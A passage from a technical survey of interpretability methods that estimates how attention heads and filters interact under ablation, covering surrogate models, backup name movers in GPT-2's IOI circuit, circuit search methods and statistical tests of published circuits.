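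A correlation of 0.65 means the formula explains about 42% of the variance in the margin. Some of the shortfall is estimation error, since 100,000 ablations are not many for fitting 22,720 weights. By a rough calculation, an additive formula fitted to unlimited data would explain about 53%, and interactions would account for the rest.

The method also worked on two language models. For GPT-2, the components were 64,512 weight vectors and the measure was the correct token's margin, averaged over the tokens in a short story. After 200,000 ablations, each of 2.5% of the components, the correlation on new ablations averaged 0.85. For Phi-2, which answered yes-or-no questions about a passage, it was 0.66. These components are much smaller than attention heads, and averaging over a whole story can hide interactions that matter for one token, so the results do not show that 144 whole heads would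 behave additively on a narrow task such as IOI.

Shah and colleagues also used the weights to find a backdoor, a hidden rule that an attacker plants through the training data. They trained a ResNet-18 on photographs, and half of those showing airplanes had a small blue square in one corner. The network learned to associate the square with airplanes, so adding it to test images reduced accuracy from 89% to 37%.

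To find the filters responsible, they took ten images with and without the square and computed COAR weights for each version. They ranked the filters by the difference between the two average weights, divided by its standard error. Ablating 25 filters, about 1% of the total, raised accuracy on images with the square to 84% and changed accuracy on clean images by at most one percentage point. Measuring the effect of ablating the 25 filters together gives stronger evidence than a ranking alone. But they already knew the trigger, and an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor would have no such pairs of images.

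### Why an additive formula can predict well despite interactions

Random ablations rarely disable a component together with its backup. If each run ablates a fraction p of a large network, it includes a given pair with probability of about p² and a given trio with probability of about p³:

| Ablation rate | Runs that ablate a given pair | Runs that ablate a given trio |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
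| 5% | 1 in 400 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 4 | 1 in 8 |

The 100,000 ablations of ResNet-50 therefore disabled each pair of components about 250 times and each trio about 12 times. An analyst who suspected a particular pair could estimate its interaction from 250 cases, but the network has 258 million pairs, far too many to fit a separate term for each.

A held-out test at the same ablation rate has the same weakness. Among 1,000 new random ablations at 5%, only two or three will include a given pair, and there is a 12% chance that any will include a given trio. A large error in those few cases barely affects the correlation.

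The game "C and (A or B)" shows how misleading this can be. For each ablation rate, we can calculate exactly the best additive formula and its prediction for the case where A and B are both off and C is on. The true loss in that case is 1, because the behaviour is lost completely.

| Ablation rate | Variance explained by the best additive formula | Predicted loss with A and B off |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | 0.10 |
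| 20% | 87% | 0.32 |
| 50% | 73% | 0.50 |

At the 5% ablation rate, the formula's predictions correlate at 0.98 with the true results but include only a tenth of the damage from ablating A and B together. Raising the rate worsens the overall fit but improves the prediction for A and B, because the fit includes more cases in which both are ablated.

A high correlation still suggests that interactions are weak on average, though any particular pair of filters could interact strongly. Each ablation of ResNet-50 disables 1,136 filters, and so about 645,000 pairs. If most pairs interacted strongly, their effects would probably make the predictions inaccurate.

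COAR's accuracy also varied with the ablation rate, as it would if ablation effects interacted. For GPT-2, the correlation was 0.89 when the test ablated 1% of components and 0.83 when it ablated 5%. For ResNet-18, it fell from 0.74 at the fitting rate of 10% to 0.68 at 15%. On ResNet-50, weights fitted at 5% predicted the effects of light ablations better than weights fitted at 10% did, but predicted those of heavy ablations less well.

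The effects of gentler ablations are closer to additive. When Shah and colleagues halved the activity of ResNet-18's filters instead of setting it to zero, the correlation stayed above 0.75 for most ablation rates from 1% to 40%. This may be because, by the curvature formula for interactions, halving two components' displacements roughly halves their separate effects but cuts their interaction to about a quarter.

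### Fewer ablations and a sparse formula

COAR needs more ablations than components, which takes a lot of compute for a large language model. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) reduced the number to between 100 and 400 by assuming that only a few heads matter for a given task. They used the Lasso, a form of regression that sets the coefficients of unimportant components to zero, and treated all interactions as noise.

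The formula was fitted to 100 random ablations of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Ablating the five heads it ranked highest for mathematics lowered accuracy on school word problems by 41 percentage points, averaged over three runs, but lowered accuracy on general benchmarks by only 1 point. Two of the five heads caused most of the drop on word problems.

The method was less reliable beyond those dominant heads. With 300 ablations, it found an average of two thirds of the top two heads by removal effect, but only 27% of the top ten. Bair and colleagues explain that the lower-ranked heads matter less, so different methods are less likely to agree on them.

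They conclude that their purpose does not require modelling interactions, but their own comparison of search methods gives reason for doubt. One search measured every head's removal effect once and took the top five. Another removed the most important head, remeasured all the others without it, and repeated this until it had five. The table gives the percentage points lost after ablating the five heads that each method chose:

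| Search | Evaluations | Mathematics | Code | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure once | 1,024 | 47.9 | 17.0 | 59.9 | 43.4 |
| Remeasure after each removal | 5,120 | 55.4 | 20.0 | 87.5 | 59.3 |
| Random ablations with the Lasso | 100 or 200 | 48.4 | 16.0 | 85.4 | 34.5 |

If the heads' effects added up, the first two searches would choose the same heads. Removing the heads chosen by remeasuring did more damage on all four tasks, probably because some heads matter more once others are removed. The Lasso came close to that result for swearing with only 200 evaluations. Its random ablations also measure heads while others are missing, so interactions can improve an additive formula even though it has no terms for them.

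### ProxySPEX: adding interactions with decision trees

A formula with a term for every pair has too many weights to fit, and terms for larger groups make the problem worse. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses decision trees to choose which interactions to include. A decision tree predicts an output through a series of yes-or-no checks, such as whether component C is running, and each check depends on the results of the earlier ones. A small tree can reproduce the game "C and (A or B)" exactly. It checks C first and predicts 0 if C is off. If C is running, it checks A and then, if A is off, B.

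ProxySPEX has four steps:

1. Run the network with random subsets of the components, where every subset is equally likely, so that each run ablates about half of them.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the results. This technique adds up many small trees, each trained on the errors left by the earlier ones.
3. Convert the trees exactly into a sum with one coefficient for each group of components that they use together, and keep only the largest coefficients. In tests on text and images, about 200 were enough.
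4. Refit those coefficients to the original data if doing so improves predictions in cross-validation, which repeatedly fits on part of the data and tests on the rest.

Apart from sign, the coefficient for a single component is half its Banzhaf value, and the coefficient for a pair is a quarter of its Banzhaf interaction score. The squared coefficients show how much of the variance comes from single components, pairs and larger groups.

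The trees work well when interactions are hierarchical, meaning that a group with a large coefficient usually contains smaller groups whose coefficients are also large. Butler and colleagues found this pattern among a model's inputs (words and image patches), but did not measure it for heads. When a group of inputs had a large coefficient, more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one member did too. In a simulation where only groups of five had any effect, the trees performed poorly. The XOR game from the previous section is a small example of the same problem, because knowing a single bit does not improve the prediction.

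They tested the method on attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 231 multiple-choice questions about American history. They studied three groups of three layers (1–3, 14–16 and 30–32), each with 96 heads. For each group, they ablated 5,000 random subsets of heads and measured accuracy on 120 of the questions, which took about two and a half hours on one GPU.

They then used the fitted formula to choose which heads to keep and tested the pruned model on the remaining 111 questions. ProxySPEX chose better sets than the Lasso in every group and at every number of heads kept. It also did better than the best of 5,000 random sets of the required size. All three methods had the same number of evaluations, so the advantage over the Lasso suggests that the interactions in the formula were useful.

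This design avoids the problem of rare pairs. Each run ablated about half of the 96 heads, so any given pair was ablated together in about 1,250 of the 5,000 runs. The rest of the network stayed intact, so each run ablated only about 5% of the model's 1,024 heads. However, the experiment could not detect an interaction between a head in layer 15 and one in layer 30.

Interactions accounted for a larger share of the variance in deeper layers, and most of the increase came from interactions between heads in the same layer, as expected if components working in parallel can replace each other. But part of the within-layer interaction comes from the ablation method. Butler and colleagues scaled up the surviving heads to compensate for the missing ones, so ablating 8 of a layer's 32 heads multiplied the output of the other 24 by 1.33. A head's effect then depends on how many others are running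 in its layer, even if the network itself only adds their outputs. They applied this scaling at every depth, so it does not by itself explain why interactions increased with depth, but its influence may differ between layers. Repeating the experiment without the scaling would show how much it contributes.

Bair and colleagues compared the two methods on mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating the five heads chosen by their additive method, which used 300 ablations, lowered accuracy by 41.1 points, while ablating the five chosen by ProxySPEX, which used 500, lowered it by 41.9. The comparison is hard to interpret because ProxySPEX had a tenth of its usual budget but searched only layers 14 to 16, which contain the two dominant heads. A method could also do well on the test by finding a few powerful heads, which an additive formula can do without predicting how heads combine.

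### Faster and more accurate estimates of interaction scores

An analyst may want Shapley or Banzhaf interaction scores instead of a list of coefficients. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduced ProxySHAP, a method for calculating these scores exactly from fitted trees. It uses the fact that a tree reaches each leaf, or final prediction, only when certain components are running and certain others are off.

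In the tree for "C and (A or B)", two leaves predict 1. One requires C and A, so its value is the product CA, which is 1 if both are running. The other requires C and B with A off, so its value is CB(1 − A) = CB − ABC. The coefficients in the sum, CA + CB − ABC, are the Möbius coefficients of the game, and any interaction index can be calculated from them. In the worst case, the conversion in ProxySPEX takes time exponential in the depth of the trees. ProxySHAP instead uses a direct formula for each leaf, so the time to calculate one score is proportional to the size of the trees.

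These scores are exact for the trees, but the trees may still approximate the network poorly. To correct for this, Thies and colleagues extend a method that Witter and colleagues used to correct Shapley values for a surrogate's errors, so that it also applies to interactions. The correction usually helps for single components, but for larger groups it can add more noise than it removes. The bound on its variance grows in proportion to n^(k−1)/m, where n is the number of components, k is the size of the group and m is the number of evaluations.

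With n = 144 heads and m = 5,000 evaluations, n^(k−1)/m is 0.03 for pairs (k = 2) and 4.1 for trios (k = 3). Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for games with fewer than 30 players. In medium-sized games, the correction helped only with budgets above 10,000 evaluations.

In tests on 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than the best earlier methods, often by a factor of ten or more. Those methods were ProxySPEX for small budgets and KernelSHAP-IQ, which extends KernelSHAP's regression to interactions, for large ones. On a model that matches images with captions, with roughly 60 to 72 players, ProxySHAP without the correction took about a tenth as long as ProxySPEX.

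None of these games had model components as players, so the accuracy on attention heads is unknown. In many of the tests on tabular data, the model being explained was itself made of boosted trees, which may favour a tree-based surrogate. But ProxySHAP kept its advantage on transformers and other kinds of model, so this can't fully explain it.

### How to check a surrogate

**The ablation code should be checked first.** *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes an easy mistake, which is to try to ablate a head by zeroing part of the output that its attention layer writes to the residual stream. The layer's final matrix has already mixed the outputs of all the heads by then, so this removes a little of every head instead of all of one. A surrogate can predict the effects of such ablations accurately and still assign them to the wrong heads. The code should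 ablate the head before the mixing step.

The analyst should hold out some random sets of components and some prompts before fitting the surrogate, then test it on the held-out sets with the held-out prompts. On a copying task in GPT-2 small, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* found a rank correlation of 0.974 between removal effects on two separate groups of prompts, so prompt choice was not a serious problem there. The analyst should also report the typical and largest errors in logits, because correlation ignores scale and can still be 1 when every prediction is half the true size.

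**The surrogate should be tested at several ablation rates.** One fitted at 5% should be tested on new ablations at, for example, 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%. If its error grows quickly with the rate, interactions become important as more components are ablated. At high rates the network may barely function, so its output becomes a poor guide to normal operation. A useful compromise is to ablate half of a small group of candidate components and leave everything else intact, as in the experiment on Llama's history questions.

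Tests should include targeted sets, which are combinations that matter for the claim but that random sampling would rarely produce. These should include the highest-scoring components together, each important component with its suspected backups, and the whole proposed circuit. Testing every pair and trio among ten components takes 165 evaluations. At a 5% ablation rate, random sampling would need about 8,000 evaluations to include one particular trio once.

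*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) shows how different the results for targeted and random sets can be. The experiment ablated heads in the first layer of a small language model and measured accuracy on a test task, which was 0.843 in the intact model:

| Ablated heads | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate head 3 | 0.831 | 0.012 |
| Candidate head 6 | 0.807 | 0.036 |
| Candidate head 14 | 0.772 | 0.071 |
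| Candidate head 15 | 0.596 | 0.247 |
| All four candidates | 0.151 | 0.692 |
| Four other heads | 0.847 | −0.004 |
| A random set | 0.831 | 0.012 |

The losses from ablating each of the four candidates alone sum to 0.366, about half the loss from ablating them together. Ablating the two comparison sets barely changed accuracy, so a test that used only such sets would not have revealed the problem. Some of the interaction could come from using accuracy as the measure.

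Random sampling has the same difficulty with the IOI circuit. Ablating 5% of GPT-2 small's 144 heads disables seven at a time, so no run could disable all three name movers and eight backups. The fitted weights would probably stay close to the individual removal effects, which add up to only about half of the joint loss that Gong and colleagues measured.

If the surrogate predicts random ablation sets well but fails on targeted ones, the analyst can add those targeted sets to the data and fit a model that allows interactions. The analyst then needs new targeted sets to test that model, because the old ones were used to fit it.

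## Selecting a circuit when components back each other up

An analyst who has scores, or a formula that predicts ablations well, still has to decide which components to call the circuit. The usual rule is to rank the components and keep the top k. When components back each other up, this rule can pick a bad set even if every score is exact.

### Exact scores, wrong circuit

Suppose the earlier behaviour, which needs C and any one of eleven interchangeable copying heads, measures 1. Ten minor components each independently add 0.03, so the intact total is 1.3. The exact Shapley values are 0.92 for C, 0.03 for each minor component and 0.008 for each copying head. A circuit of the eleven highest scorers therefore contains C and the ten minor components, which alone produce only 23% of the total, while C and any single copying head produce 77%. Ranking by removal effect selects the same poor circuit,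 because removing any one copying head changes nothing.

A ranking also cannot always give the best set at every size, because its top k components always include its top k − 1, while the best sets need not be nested. Suppose X alone produces 0.6 of a behaviour, Y and Z together produce all of it, and neither Y nor Z adds anything without the other. The best single component is X and the best pair is Y and Z, so no ranking gets both sizes right. The exact Shapley values are 0.4 for X and 0.3 each for Y and Z, so the top two are X and one of the others.

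| Pair | Behaviour when only the pair runs | Loss when the pair is ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Y and Z | 1 | 0.4 |
| X and Y, or X and Z | 0.6 | 1 |

When components back each other up, the pair that best reproduces the behaviour on its own can be the pair whose ablation disrupts it least. An analyst therefore has to decide, before searching, whether to look for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour or one whose removal stops it.

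Searching for the smallest set of components that produces a behaviour can miss backups, and so can searching for the smallest set whose ablation stops it. If a behaviour needs C and at least one of A or B, the first search returns C with either A or B, and the second returns C alone, so neither finds both A and B.

### Treating the circuit as logic gates

One approach is to work out how components combine before deciding which to keep. Chen, Zhu and colleagues did this in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), which describes circuits in terms of AND, OR and ADDER gates. An ADDER is the additive network from the first section. According to Gong and colleagues' summary of the work, standard searches can miss OR-like paths, and combining removal with restoration recovers them.

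In a network with two components, comparing removal and restoration effects distinguishes the three gates. Gates that feed into other gates are harder to identify. In "C and (A or B)", removing A from the intact network and restoring it to the fully ablated one both have zero effect, so these two tests miss A. The experimenter can detect the OR gate only by keeping C running while testing A and B.

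### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues start from a set of components that the analyst already believes to be important, such as the three name movers. They call it the primary set and look for components that matter more once it is gone. For a primary set P and a candidate u, their score is

growth(u) = E(u, with P ablated) − E(u, in the intact model).

E is the size of the change in the model's output when u is ablated. To compute it, the analyst records the change in every token's logit, takes the variance of those changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities, and averages over prompts. If ablation adds the same amount to every logit, the probabilities don't change and E is 0. The prompts don't need to come with correct answers.

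E squares the changes, so it doesn't record their direction. A head that does more harm once P is gone can therefore rank as high as one that helps more. If E were instead the loss in the margin, growth would equal the negative of the interaction between u and P, so redundancy would give a positive score.

Scoring 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small takes 283 evaluations in addition to a run of the intact model. Scoring the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B took about six minutes on one GPU.

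#### Why the intact model is not enough

The paper proves that some backups cannot be found from measurements of single components in the intact model. The proof uses an OR network with an extra component that does nothing. Let q be 1 when the primary component runs and 0 when it is ablated, and let b be the same for the backup. Together they contribute

q + (1 − q)b.

The extra component, n, has the same activity as the backup, but nothing later in the network uses its output. While the primary runs, the contribution is 1 whatever b is, so ablating either the backup or n changes nothing, and the gradient is 0 for both. Any score based only on a single component's activity, gradient and ablation effect therefore gives the two equal values. Once the primary is ablated, the contribution equals b, so ablating the backup destroys the behaviour, while ablating n still has no effect.

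The proof does not cover Shapley values or restoration effects, which use networks with the primary ablated and would distinguish the backup from n. It also does not cover relations between components, one of which worked well in practice.

#### Finding the IOI backups

Gong and colleagues took the name movers as P and checked how highly each method ranked the eight documented backups among the other heads. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen documented backup outranks a randomly chosen head that isn't one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

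| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Removal effect in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient method in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect after ablating the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth | 0.941 |
| Similarity to the name movers' activity in the intact model | 0.93 |

Ranking heads only by their effect after the name movers are ablated works less well, because heads that were already important also rank high. Subtracting each head's effect in the intact model removes them from the top of the ranking.

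The AUC overstates how good the top of the ranking is. Only four of the eight documented backups are in the top eight, and about six are in the top twenty. Ranking by the ratio of the two effects instead of their difference puts all eight in the top twenty, with an AUC of 0.984, but the ratio becomes unstable when the intact effect is close to 0.

The comparison also somewhat favours growth, because Wang and colleagues had identified these backups by ablating the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore used only the intact model to define a second reference set of five heads that attend to the correct name and can copy it, but contribute little. Growth ranked these heads with an AUC of 0.983.

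They also tested whether any similar disruption would reveal the backups. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 sets closest to the name movers in damage to the margin, change in the output and depth in the network. With these as P, the AUC averaged 0.40, below chance. Revealing the backups therefore depends on which heads are ablated, not just on how much the ablation disturbs the model.

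The choice of P therefore matters, and the analyst has to make it. The method still works well when P is incomplete: with only one of the three name movers in P, the AUC was 0.94. Adding wrong heads does more damage. One head from outside the circuit reduced the AUC to 0.92, and four reduced it to 0.74.

#### Adding the backups to the circuit

A complete circuit should respond to further ablations as the full model does. Gong and colleagues measured how much the margin fell when they ablated the name movers, first in the full model and then in the circuit with all other heads ablated. They define incompleteness as the difference between the two decreases. Incompleteness was 0.47 for the circuit without backups and 0.24 after they added the eight heads with the most growth.

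They then asked whether ablating the selected heads along with the name movers had the same effect as ablating the documented backups along with the name movers. The right-hand column below gives the average difference in the margin between the two ablations.

| Heads added to the circuit | Incompleteness | Difference from the documented backups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | – |
| Eight random heads | 0.50 | 1.24 |
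| Top eight by growth | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Top eight by effect after ablating the name movers | 0.18 | 1.71 |

The simpler ranking has the lowest incompleteness, but its heads behave least like the documented backups, so low incompleteness is weak evidence that a search has found the right heads. Gong and colleagues describe the heads selected by growth as a close match, but a difference of 0.99 logits is large compared with the intact model's margin of 2.57, and random heads are only slightly worse.

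A more direct test is to stop the selected heads from responding. The experimenters ablated the name movers, then held the eight heads with the most growth to the outputs they had in the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads, so the selected heads account for some of the repair. Fixing other sets of heads lowered the margin even more. One of those sets, chosen by a gradient method, contained none of the documented backups, so the size of the fall alone does not identify a backup.

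The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. Across twelve tests on IOI and repeated sequences, the rank correlation between a head's growth and the repair it carried averaged only 0.12. In eight other models that continue repeated sequences, ablating the main induction heads together with ten heads chosen by growth did more damage than ablating them together with ten random heads, 6.7 times as much on average. But ten heads chosen by a gradient method in the intact model did about the same, at 6.9 times.

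### Preemption and witnesses

When the primary set is unknown, *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) borrows an idea from the philosophy of causation. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Her throw broke the bottle, even though Billy's rock would have broken it if she had not thrown. Philosophers call this preemption, and a name mover with a backup is a similar case.

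The proposed solution is to hold part of the situation, called a witness, fixed. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock misses, as it did, then the bottle doesn't break without Suzy's throw. In a network, the witnesses are components downstream of the ablated set, and the experimenter fixes their outputs at the values they had on the original prompt so that they cannot compensate.

Because the right witnesses are unknown, the method averages over different choices. In the IOI circuit, this reverses the order of the two groups:

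| Group | Ordinary removal effect | Removal effect with witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backup name movers | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Pinning blocks every response to the ablation, including those through which the ablated component normally affects the output. The S-inhibition heads affect the answer by steering the name movers, so pinning the name movers removes most of that effect. Witnesses are therefore likely to help identify components near the output but hide some of those further upstream.

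### JuntaLearner: learning which sets to ablate

Even without witnesses, ablating a name mover and its backups together reveals their joint effect. The difficulty is finding such sets among all the possible ones. JuntaLearner, the search method in the same paper, learns which sets to try:

1. Give every head an adjustable weight, starting with equal weights.
2. Add random noise to the weights and select the k heads with the highest totals. Repeat this to get several sets.
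3. Ablate each set by swapping in outputs from a changed prompt, with or without witnesses, and measure the loss in the margin.
4. Use gradients to adjust the weights, so that sets causing larger losses become more likely.
5. Reduce k in stages, for example from 20 to 1 in GPT-2 small, keeping the learned weights.

Large sets can expose redundant groups of heads early on, and smaller sets later help separate the heads within each group. The method then ranks the heads by their accumulated gradients, which limits the influence of any single step. Its circuits are nested, so it cannot solve the problem with X, Y and Z.

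Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the method on five tasks in each of three models. They averaged each measure over circuit sizes, giving more weight to small circuits and no extra credit for scores above 1. For specificity, they also gave no credit when ablating a circuit improved performance on other tasks.

| Method | Necessity | Faithfulness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
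| JuntaLearner, one default per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact removal effects of single heads, ranked with their signs | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Exact removal effects, ranked by absolute size | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

JuntaLearner's default barely improves on exact single-head scores. The top row is better, but it comes from choosing the best of at least 24 configurations for each task, and no such selection was made for the single-head scores. Keeping the sign of a removal effect makes a bigger difference than replacing the scores with JuntaLearner's default. Ranking by absolute size instead puts heads that oppose the behaviour, such as negative name movers, near the top.

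JuntaLearner has a clearer advantage on the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, where its default version beat the other attribution methods on all three measures with the five tasks combined. It took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact single-head scores, because its running time does not grow with the number of heads. On the two smaller models, it was two to eight times slower than exact scoring.

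The default settings for all three models use no witnesses. Pinning every eligible head as a witness lowered necessity, specificity and faithfulness on GPT-2 small and Llama. On Qwen3-1.7B, it improved specificity but lowered the other two. So although pinning puts the name movers above their backups, it does not account for the method's average results. Those depend more on starting with large sets of heads and shrinking them, which did better in all three models than training on single heads throughout.

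### Matryoshka attribution: searching for a set to keep

JuntaLearner ablates the selected set, whereas *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) keeps the selected set and ablates everything else. It learns a score for each component. At every training step, the method picks a random circuit size k and converts the scores into values between 0 and 1 that add up to k. A component with a value of 1 runs normally, one with a value of 0 takes its output from a contrasting prompt, and values in between mix the two outputs. The method then uses gradients to adjust the scores to improve the behaviour.

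One run therefore produces a single ranking that has to work at every size. In the example with X, Y and Z, ranking X first gives 0.6 at both size one and size two, a total of 1.2. Ranking Y and Z first gives 0 and then 1, a total of 1. A ranking that counts both sizes equally would therefore put X first and miss the best pair, Y and Z.

In practice, this compromise may do little harm. Arora and colleagues also ran two older search methods separately for different circuit sizes, so the resulting circuits did not have to be nested. On average, a larger circuit contained 97% of a smaller one's components with one method and 90% with the other. For the IOI task in GPT-2, the figure was 100% with both methods. But these searches are approximate, so they may have missed better circuits that were not nested.

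Matryoshka attribution ranks first on the circuit-finding part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, with an average score of 5.6 against the runner-up's 1.95. The score is the area under the faithfulness curve across circuit sizes. A circuit that matched the intact model at every size would score 1, so 5.6 means that these circuits often exceed the intact model's performance on this measure. The method was trained to maximise the right answer's margin, which rewards leaving out components that oppose that answer. It accepts other objectives, so an analyst who wants a faithful copy could penalise distance from the intact model's output instead.

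Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two methods on twelve combinations of model and task from this benchmark. When they penalised deviations in either direction, JuntaLearner scored 9.1 out of 12 and Matryoshka attribution scored 1.0. When they ignored the excess and gave small circuits more weight, Matryoshka attribution had better faithfulness. JuntaLearner's default had higher necessity in twelve of their own fifteen combinations. These results fit the methods' opposite training goals, and the choice of method should depend on whether the claim is about reproducing a behaviour or stopping it.

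### A search can find a pathway the model never used

Searches for a set of components to keep also risk selecting components that were silent in the intact model. The searches ablate most of the network, which can activate these components, and then keep them because they preserve the output.

In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021), Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues demonstrated this in an image classifier. For each of 1,000 images, they searched for a small set of neurons that would preserve the network's response when all the others were set to zero. They then counted how many of the selected neurons were dead, meaning they output zero for that image in the intact network. A dead neuron can become active when a neuron that was inhibiting it is removed.

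They designed one search to fail by having it repeatedly remove the least important neuron that was still active, which left the dead neurons in place. When it had removed 90% of all neurons, about 69% of those left had originally been dead. Even with the mildest published method they tested, about 8% of the selected neurons were dead. That method started with every neuron fully on. When it started from random values instead, its selection was much further from the original pathway.

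Khakzar and colleagues recommend selecting neurons by their contribution in the intact network. They prove that a dead neuron has a Shapley value of 0, but their game includes only neurons in the same layer. The earlier layers stay intact, so no ablation in the game can activate the neuron. In a game that spans several layers, ablating an earlier neuron could activate it, and its Shapley value could then be well above 0.

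A dormant backup looks very similar to one of these dead neurons, since both do little in the intact model and become active after an ablation. Khakzar and colleagues treat such components as artefacts, while Gong and colleagues treat them as missing parts of the circuit. A description of how the model normally produces an answer should leave dormant components out, but someone trying to remove the behaviour needs to know about them. Selecting components by their contribution in the intact network excludes the backups along with the artefacts, because both contribute little there.

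An analyst can tell the two cases apart by measuring each selected component's output and direct contribution twice, once in the intact model and once with the rest of N ablated. A large increase means that the search may have recruited the component. Attention heads rarely output exactly zero, so the analyst has to choose a threshold. For example, the direct contribution of the backup L10H6 rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers.

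### Do all eight IOI backups respond to the name movers?

The IOI findings seem to conflict. Gong and colleagues recovered the eight backups as a group, but *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reported that three of them barely interact with the name movers. This may be because Gong and colleagues ablated with zeros, while the other paper used outputs from matched sentences.

The backups still stood out as a group when Gong and colleagues repeated their ranking with average outputs, outputs from random prompts, and random values with the same mean and spread, so zero ablation alone does not explain the result. The AUC was between 0.961 and 0.974, slightly higher than with zeros. They did not try matched sentences. To check how much of the effect came from normalisation, they held its scale fixed, and the backups kept about 81% of their growth.

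The choice of replacement values probably affects the size of the interactions. When activations were replaced with zeros, the average effect of removing a backup rose from 0.046 to 0.102 once the name movers were gone, an increase of about 0.45 summed over all eight backups. When the replacements came from matched sentences, the increase for L11H2 alone was 0.60. The prompts also differed, so the replacement values may not account for the whole difference.

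But both findings can be true even if the ablation method was the same. An AUC of 0.941 is possible even if some backups respond weakly, and about two of the eight fell outside the top twenty in the growth ranking. L9H0 and L9H7 also cannot change their outputs when the name movers are ablated, because they are in the same layer as two of the name movers and in an earlier layer than the third. Any change in their effects must arise in later layers. The term "backup name mover" therefore covers both heads that take over copying and heads that were already copying in parallel.

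A small experiment could show how much the choice of ablation method matters. It would measure how much ablating each of the eight backup heads lowers the margin, both with the name movers intact and with them ablated, using zeros and then matched sentences on the same prompts. This takes 35 runs per batch: one intact run, two with only the name movers ablated, and 32 with one of the backups ablated.

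## Testing whether a behaviour depends on the selected circuit

A circuit's faithfulness, necessity and specificity are hard to judge without comparing it to other sets of components of the same size. If ablating a circuit removes 60% of a behaviour, the circuit may be important, or the model may be so fragile that ablating any set of that size would remove as much. The test should also use new prompts, because a search over thousands of sets will select some that scored well by luck on the prompts it used.

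Li and Subramani studied circuits for six tasks, selecting each circuit on 1,000 prompts and testing it on 200 others. As a control, they also ablated a random set of components from outside the circuit, with the same numbers of heads and MLP layers. They measured necessity as the extra accuracy lost by ablating the circuit instead of the control, divided by the intact model's accuracy.

An analyst should match the control's depth as well, because damage to an early layer affects every later layer. Matching is sometimes impossible. Gemma-2-2B has 26 MLP layers, and its circuit for addition contains about 24 of them, so a control from outside the circuit must be almost entirely attention heads. The comparison then mostly shows that MLP layers matter more than heads.

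### Completeness and minimality

The IOI study introduced two further criteria, completeness and minimality. Wang and colleagues define a circuit C as complete if v(C∖K) is close to v(N∖K) for every set K of components in C, though Gong and colleagues tested this only for the name movers. Wang and colleagues call C minimal if every component matters in some context, meaning that for some K, removing the component from C∖K clearly changes the score.

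Completeness includes two of the earlier tests. When K is empty, it requires v(C) to be close to v(N), so faithfulness must be near 1. When K is the whole circuit, it requires v(N∖C) to be close to v(∅), so necessity must be near 1. The sets in between reveal missing backups, as the toy networks show:

| Network | Circuit | Faithfulness | Necessity | Largest completeness gap | Components whose removal alone changes the circuit's score |
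|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | 1 | 0 | 1 | A |
| A and B | A | 0 | 1 | 1 | None |
| C and (A or B) | A, C | 1 | 1 | 1 | A, C |
| C and (A or B) | A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 0 | C |

The circuit of A and C has perfect faithfulness and necessity, and it needs both components. But ablating A destroys the behaviour only in the circuit, because in the full model B compensates for the loss. Adding B makes the circuit complete, but removing components one at a time then makes A and B each look dispensable. Wang and colleagues' definition avoids this mistake, because A matters once B has been removed.

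A circuit of 26 heads has 67 million possible sets K, so an analyst can test only a sample, plus any groups likely to contain backups. A circuit could pass all these tests and still fail on specificity, because none of them measures another behaviour.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits from earlier work. Two came from programs compiled with Tracr, so the correct circuits were known. The other four are from trained transformers and perform IOI, choose a later year in a date range, continue a repeated sequence (induction), and complete the documentation of a Python function. All six consist of connections between components.

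Three of the tests are strict:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to score higher on a random prompt. The circuit fails if the data show that it wins on less than 40% or more than 60% of prompts.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is ablated, the remaining model's scores should be statistically independent of the intact model's scores.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection should change the circuit's score more than removing a connection from a random path that the researchers added to the circuit.

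| | Compiled (both) | Induction | Documentation | IOI | Date range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |

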